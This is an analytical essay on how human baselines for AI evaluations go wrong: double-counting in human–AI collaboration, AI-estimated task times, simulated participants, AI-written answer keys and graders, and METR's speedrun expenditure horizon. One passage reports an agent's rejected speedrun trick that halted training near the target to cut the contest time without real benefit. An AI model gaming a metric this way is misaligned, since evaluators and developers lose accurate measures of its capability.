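*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why human–AI combinations fail even when the AI has useful information. In its model, the benefit of AI help is the value of the information the AI adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for using that help badly. The paper studies the penalty that comes from double-counting. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same blood test, a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts the test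 twice. Suppose the patient had a 20% chance of the disease before the test, and the result multiplies the odds by four. The correct probability is then 50%, but a doctor who counts the test twice arrives at 80% and may treat a patient who should have waited.

A small example shows how the effect changes as AI improves. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging 12 equally good measurements. The AI averages its own set of measurements, three-quarters of which the person already has. The person then pools the two averages, weighting each by its number of measurements, as if none were shared. The table gives the expected squared error, scaled so that a single measurement has an expected squared error of 1.

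| AI's measurements | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.086 | Person alone |
| 8 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.080 | Person with AI |
| 16 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.066 | AI alone |

The weak AI slightly worsens the person's answer, because it contributes one new measurement and makes the person count three old ones twice. The medium AI adds enough to outweigh the double-counting. The strong AI has everything the person has and more, so the person can only distort its answer. Amin and colleagues find this sequence when the overlap is moderate. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With very high overlap, the combination is never the best choice, because the person alone does best until the AI alone does. In every case, the AI alone eventually does best unless people get better at using it.

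The theory fits some earlier evidence. In one experiment that Amin and colleagues cite, AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in certain cases. The theory fits ordinary work with a chatbot less well, because the person in the model receives one recommendation and makes one decision, whereas a chatbot user can ask what the answer is based on and discover the overlap. The model also leaves out tasks in which the person decides what is worth doing.

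### Signs that an assisted baseline has gone wrong

Poorly trained participants make AI help look weaker than it is. One warning sign is a person-with-AI score below the AI-alone score, since people who knew how to use the model could at least have copied its answers. Another is a score that is still rising when the study ends. The link between AI use and success is harder to interpret. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better on the one task that Hong and colleagues could analyse this way. This might mean that four hours of training was too little, or that people who were stuck asked more questions. Giving a random half of the AI group extra training would show which explanation is right.

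An assisted baseline also goes out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, when the models its participants had used were no longer the best available. Rerunning the AI-alone arm with the latest model is an easy check. If the new score is well above the old one, the person-with-AI score is probably too low as well. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls for a new trial about every six months, separate from the companies' release schedules. It says the main obstacle, ahead of cost, is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations.

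Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps by predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. With so few uplift trials to learn from, such predictions would be little better than guesses for now, and the novices' results are a reason not to trust benchmarks here. Another option, based on METR's fixed task, is to chain comparisons between models. If people work twice as fast with an older model as they did unaided, and 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with the older one, the newer model's total speed-up is about 3.6. Such a chain could connect new models to an unaided baseline from years ago, when people willing to work without AI were easier to find. Every comparison would have to use the same kind of task, and the errors would multiply along with the speed-ups.

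Some participants forward the AI's answers unchanged. Researchers can detect this by checking the logs for submissions that match the model's last message, or by checking whether participants hand in nearly all of the AI's wrong answers. If most users of a product would do the same, a baseline full of forwarded answers describes them accurately. It is misleading if participants forward answers because the study pays a flat fee and a bad answer has no consequences for them, while the professionals they represent would lose a client over one. A bonus for correcting the AI's mistakes would bring the study's incentives closer to those of the job.

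Ceiling effects hide uplift. In the complementarity study, GPT-5-mini got 98.3% on one set of factual questions, which left people less than two points to add, so the researchers dropped that set from their tests of combined answers. Mercor had the same problem when its model scored 100% on the accounting tasks without an accountant. A high human score also limits measurable uplift, though less severely. Someone who gets 80% alone can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, while someone who gets 20% could improve fivefold, so experts may seem to benefit less from AI than novices only because their scores started higher. Evaluators can check for a ceiling by running the AI alone before they recruit anyone. If it scores near the maximum, they need harder tasks or an outcome that can still improve, such as active human time.

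## Judging models against a baseline that AI helped produce

Testing people takes time and money, so some evaluators use an AI system to produce part of the human baseline. The AI may estimate how long people would take, simulate the participants, or write the answers that markers use to score people's work.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long office tasks, recruited 20 people and had at least two of them do each task without a language model. A third person did the task if the first two took very different times. A language model can estimate these times from the task descriptions in minutes, but its mistakes may be related to the abilities of the models under test.

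### Asking a model how long people would take

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one of them, a program has to learn to identify which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points, some of them noise. Timing people was too expensive, so four language models estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores. The models received the task, the researcher's tools and limits, and examples of AI-written code with their scores.

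With these times, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate of 12. The difference could be noise, because 38 hours is well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee quotes for METR's figure. But the four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, which makes any single estimate hard to trust.

METR (2026) used AI estimates to measure how much time coding agents save. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-5 read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided those estimates by the time the staff actually spent, which gave a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13.

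In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate how long experts would take on tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Cybench (hacking challenges from competitions). Human estimators make mistakes too, as *FrontierFinance* (2026) found when a finance professional estimated how long its tasks would take and analysts then did them. The table compares these studies' estimates with figures from people.

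| Study | Estimator | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | Four language models | The author's own estimates for three tasks | 3 to 8 times as long |
| METR, coding sessions | GPT-5 | 34 estimates by staff | Within 2 to 3 times on average, mostly too long |
| Liu and colleagues, software repairs | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Programmers' time bands | Too little difference between short and long tasks |
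| Liu and colleagues, hacking challenges | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Recorded first-solve times | Roughly the right order, but too long |
| *FrontierFinance* | A finance professional | Measured times | 31% too short |

Only the last two comparisons use recorded human times. The other three compare one estimate with another. The hacking comparison is a harsh test because it uses first-solve times, each set by whoever finished first in a competition. A correct estimate for a typical expert should be longer.

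GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the METR staff's on a logarithmic scale. Constant errors don't lower a correlation, so estimates that were all exactly three times too long would still have a correlation of 1. The result may also not carry over to other work. METR notes that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tickets from software projects, the correlation was 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.67 for people's estimates.

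The finance professional expected the tasks to take 12.5 hours on average, but they took more than 18. Analysts spent some of the extra time following the test's marking criteria, which were unfamiliar to them. An AI estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 is therefore no worse than this expert's. However, most of the AI estimates in the table were too long, which makes models look more capable than they are.

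Even an accurate estimate of how long work would take without AI can mislead if nobody would have done the work by hand. One METR employee reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those pieces made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

### What a 1% speed-up costs in human work

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) used the contest to find what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. This required knowing how much human work it takes to make training 1% faster.

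Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1% improvement. METR also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and discussion behind each record and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed, which came to about 10 hours per 1%. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

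METR adjusted one of the two methods to match the other. Opus 4.6's estimates for the six records added up to about 90 hours, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58 to bring that total up to the contributors' 142. This raised the method's result from 10 hours to about 16. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* reported that both methods gave roughly 16 hours, and METR's own summary gives the same impression.

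After this correction, the two methods have to agree on the six records, so comparing them doesn't show that 16 is right. It does show that those records were fairly typical by Opus 4.6's estimates, which before correction came to about 9 hours per 1% on the six and 10 overall. The correction factor has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which gives a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900. The estimates also matched poorly on individual records. One contributor recalled 40 hours of reading and experiments for a small code change that Opus 4.6 put at about 7 hours.

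Comparing the two methods also can't expose anything that both leave out. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and METR did not include those hours. Spread over that person's 18 records, they come to about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. Both methods also assume the same wage, although most of the speedrun's contributors weren't paid for their work.

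METR reports that the human effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same as training got faster. This is surprising because the easy gains should run out first. Opus 4.6's effort estimates had almost no correlation with the order of the records or the size of their gains. Stable effort would produce that pattern, but so would estimates that were mostly noise. The contributors also described their effort as stable, which is better evidence.

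The prompt partly determined another result. Opus 4.6 estimated that original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1% as ideas borrowed from elsewhere, but its prompt included the claim that invented techniques need more exploration than imported ones, and an instruction to allow for this. METR (2026) had also used Claude Code to help sort the records into these two categories.

The choice of human cost has a large effect on the agents' results. METR calculated the expenditure horizons of its two best models under three assumptions:

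| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 is ahead at the two higher costs and slightly behind at the lowest, so the human figure affects both which model appears better and how the two models compare with people.

### How wrong times change a time horizon

If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every model's time horizon would double too, because METR's formula depends only on the ratio between the two. The quality of the fit and the time horizon's doubling time would stay the same, so the mistake could not be detected from the results.

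An error that grows with difficulty also changes the trend. WeirdML's author estimated the times for three tasks before seeing the models' estimates. The models' estimates were about 3 times as long as the author's for the lowest score and 8 times as long for the highest. Correcting for this lengthened the estimated doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The intervals around the two figures overlap, and both figures are in the same range as METR's results, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizons.

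AI estimates can also make the method look more accurate than it is. Suppose two tasks each take people exactly an hour, and a model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10%. With measured times, the curve predicts the same success rate for both, so it is badly wrong about at least one. Suppose instead that the times come from an AI estimator that rates as hard the same tasks the model fails, and it estimates 15 minutes for the first task and 4 hours for the second. A curve with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1.1 then fits both results. Human time appears to explain the model's success, although people took equally long on both tasks.

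Something like this may have happened with WeirdML. The author fitted GPT-5's results separately for low, medium and high scores, which should all give the same time horizon if human time is a good measure of difficulty. The horizons were closer together with the models' estimates of human time than with the same estimates corrected to match the author's own. Perhaps the models estimated human times better than the author did, or their estimates tracked how difficult the tasks are for AI. Timing people on the tasks could show which explanation is right, but the fit can't.

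Liu and colleagues go further and infer how long tasks take humans from AI results alone. Their method rates each task's difficulty by which models solve it. It then converts difficulty into hours using the human times for METR's original 170 tasks, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying the time by 2.26. On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded ones. This was much more accurate than asking GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the times directly.

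This is impressive for a method that needs no new human data, but the Cybench test left out every task that no model had solved. Evaluators most need human times for those tasks, because new models will solve them next. The conversion is also unreliable for short tasks, because the curve that Nguyen and Fithian found has a flat stretch where a task that takes people 3 minutes can have nearly the same rating as one that takes them 25 minutes.

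Liu and colleagues found that horizons double about every six months and describe this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent because they added AI results from other benchmarks but converted them using METR's human times, so any systematic error in those times carries over. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty for AI against human time alongside any horizon, so that readers can see where the two diverge. If the human times were estimated from AI results, the plot will show close agreement even if the times are wrong.

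Companies' internal figures can have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks "estimated to require" two to four hours of human work. If those estimates were twice the true times, the 46% would apply to tasks that take people one to two hours.

### Simulated participants

A language model can also answer a test as if it were a particular person, as Westwood's survey program did. Its score is then a prediction of how well such a person would do, which may differ from how well real people do.

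Test designers use a more systematic version to find out how hard questions are. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Scarlatos and colleagues in which a language model simulates a population of students, each with an assigned level of ability. Software marks the answers and uses them to estimate each question's difficulty. Researchers need to give at least some of the questions to real students to check these estimates.

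A check of simulated people against real ones should compare the spread of scores and which questions each group gets wrong, as well as the average score. Suppose both groups average 60%, but the standard deviation is 20 points for real people and 5 for simulated ones. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a model that scores 70% beats 69% of the real people and 98% of the simulated ones.

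Simulating more participants doesn't make the baseline more accurate. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 10,000 simulated participants would give a standard error of only 0.2 points. But if the language model overestimates what people know by 10 points, the average will still be 10 points too high.

Simulated answers are useful before a study for finding confusing instructions or questions that are far too easy. Researchers can correct those problems when real people take the test, but they lose that chance if they use the simulated scores as the final human baseline.

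### Answer keys written by AI

When AI writes the answer key, people's scores may be wrong even if they take the test themselves. The key can be a list of correct answers, a reference solution or a set of marking criteria. Using an AI grader to decide whether each answer is acceptable has much the same effect.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10% of items. On the correctly keyed items, people are right 90% of the time and the model 85%. On the miskeyed items, the model gives the key's wrong answer 60% of the time, and people never do.

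| Share of all items marked correct | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly keyed items | 81% | 76.5% |
| Miskeyed items | 0% | 6% |
| Total | 81% | 82.5% |

The model appears to beat people by 1.5 points. If people are as accurate on the miskeyed items as on the rest, their true accuracy on the whole test is 90%. The model's true accuracy is at most 80.5%, because it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 6% of items.

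The shared mistakes cause the reversal. If the model never repeated the key's errors, it would score 76.5% and people would stay ahead. In this example, the model moves ahead once it repeats more than 45% of those errors. Even at a 60% repeat rate, people stay ahead when less than about 7.7% of the key is wrong.

An AI-written answer key can favour a model even if that model hasn't trained on similar items, because it may share misconceptions with the model that wrote the key. Human-written keys can also favour models that have trained on similar items, as SuperGLUE's did.

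The use of AI graders raises a similar concern. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to grade work on GDPval's professional tasks and also included it among the models they compared. They ranked Claude Opus 4.5 higher, but the grading could still have been slightly biased in Gemini's favor. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with human experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, which shows it was useful, but its mistakes may still have affected some models more than others.

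Researchers often correct a key by reviewing the questions that a strong model was marked wrong on, because some of these turn out to be errors in the key. This can make the problem harder to see. In the example, the review would find the miskeyed items on which the model disagreed with the key (4% of the test) but miss those on which it made the same mistake as the key (6%). The key would be more accurate, but the model would still lead, with a score of up to 86.5% against 84.6% for people.

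### When assisted people set the bar

A baseline from people who used AI can be a fair standard for a workplace, but calling it a "human baseline" may hide how much of the performance came from the AI. Suppose specialists score 40% on a test of laboratory problems without AI and 70% with last year's model, which scores 68% alone. This year's model scores 69% alone, just below the assisted baseline but 29 points above the specialists' unassisted score.

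A developer could accurately report that the new model is slightly below experts who use AI. If the developer writes only "below human experts", readers will miss that the model is 29 points above experts working alone. Last year's model would have crossed a safety threshold set at unaided expert performance. The 70% scored by experts using AI is also only two points above that model's score, so "matching humans" on this test means little more than matching last year's AI. Undisclosed AI use can raise a supposedly unaided baseline in the same way.

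The speedrun has a mild version of this problem. METR found that four of the first 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR later started its own agents from record 78, when some of the gains that agents can find had already been made. This probably made the agents look a little worse, though four records are too few to have changed the result much. The public history also leaves out failed attempts and doesn't show how much people guided the agents.

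A baseline that is too low causes the opposite error, a false claim that the model is better than people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how large this error could be. It uses the reliability of METR's baseliners as its standard. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would fall to 35.9 minutes.

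AI-produced baselines can be too low for other reasons. If an AI estimates that a task would take people 10 hours when it would take them 4, a model that finishes the task looks more capable than it is. The same happens if simulated experts know less than real ones. Overestimating a model makes safety decisions more cautious, but people could lose their jobs if the overestimate is used to claim that the model can replace staff.

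### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy is to measure people on a random sample of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that take people eight hours on average. Timing two people on every task would require 1,600 hours, or $240,000 at $150 an hour. Timing them on 15 tasks would cost $36,000. If the ratio of measured to estimated time typically varies by a factor of two between tasks, the sample would give the average ratio to within a factor of about 1.5.

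The sample has to include long tasks, since errors may grow with length, and it has to be random. METR chose its six speedrun records to cover different kinds of improvement, and all six came from two of the most prolific contributors, who may work faster than others. The way human times are averaged also affects the baseline. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* averages the two shortest valid times, so if three people take 3, 4 and 8 hours, it records 3.5 hours instead of the mean of all three, 5 hours.

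Evaluators can also use a different developer's model to write the key or mark the answers. This has little downside unless the best available model is the one under test. In the earlier example, if this cut the rate of shared mistakes from 60% to 30%, the model's score would fall to 79.5% and people would be ahead again. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they will still share some mistakes.

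Evaluators can address shared mistakes more directly by having people answer the questions without seeing the key. At 15 minutes per question, a 400-question test takes each checker 100 hours. Checking a random 100 questions takes 25 hours and gives a rough estimate of the key's error rate. If the key is wrong on 10 of them, its error rate on the whole test is probably between 5% and 18%. When evaluators already have human answers, they can start with the questions on which most people disagree with the key. This takes little time and finds errors that a review of the model's mistakes would miss.

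The speedrun shows how much an expert's check can change a result. METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the agents' improvements were good enough to adopt. The maintainer accepted about 70% of them, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick stopped training part of the model once it was very close to the target, which lowered the contest time but was too fragile to be useful elsewhere.

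Evaluators should also freeze and date the baseline, and record the estimating model's version, the prompt and every individual estimate. Otherwise a new estimator could change the human baseline even though human performance hasn't changed. WeirdML's estimators sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more, so replacing one with another could change a time horizon by a similar factor. Changing the tasks can also change the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Readers could see why because METR had numbered the two versions and published both results.

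Published human solutions to a frozen baseline's tasks can end up in a model's training data. When METR started agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used one that people had found after that date. METR excluded those runs. A frozen baseline therefore needs tasks that stay private or a starting point more recent than the model's training data.

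Finally, evaluators should publish the AI-produced figure next to the measured one, and assisted scores next to unaided ones. To do this, they usually need to have paid for at least a sample of human work.

### When an AI-produced baseline is good enough

An AI-produced baseline is good enough if the conclusion would still hold under the largest error that a check against people makes plausible. METR's main conclusion about the speedrun meets this standard. People had done work worth about $250,000, while the best agent's expenditure horizon was $3,300, or 1.3% of that. If human work really cost four times as much, the total would be about $1 million and the horizon $14,400, or 1.4%. Either way, the agents contributed little by themselves. This conclusion covers only the models METR tested, and The Decoder points out that stronger models, including Opus 5, were already available.

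The same baseline can't show whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 is better, because their order changes with the assumed human cost. AI-estimated times are more useful for following a trend over several years, since an error that changes all the times by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. They are also a cheap way to decide which tasks are worth paying people to do.

AI-estimated task times are a poor basis for a safety decision when the result is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model has a time horizon of 40 hours, and AI-estimated times give a horizon of 38. If the estimates are 3 to 8 times too long, as WeirdML's author believed the ones checked were, the true horizon is 5 to 13 hours. If they are 37% too short, like Opus 4.6's estimates for the six speedrun records, the true horizon is about 60 hours and the model has already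 crossed the threshold. The developer needs to either time people on the tasks before deciding or apply the safeguards without waiting for those times.
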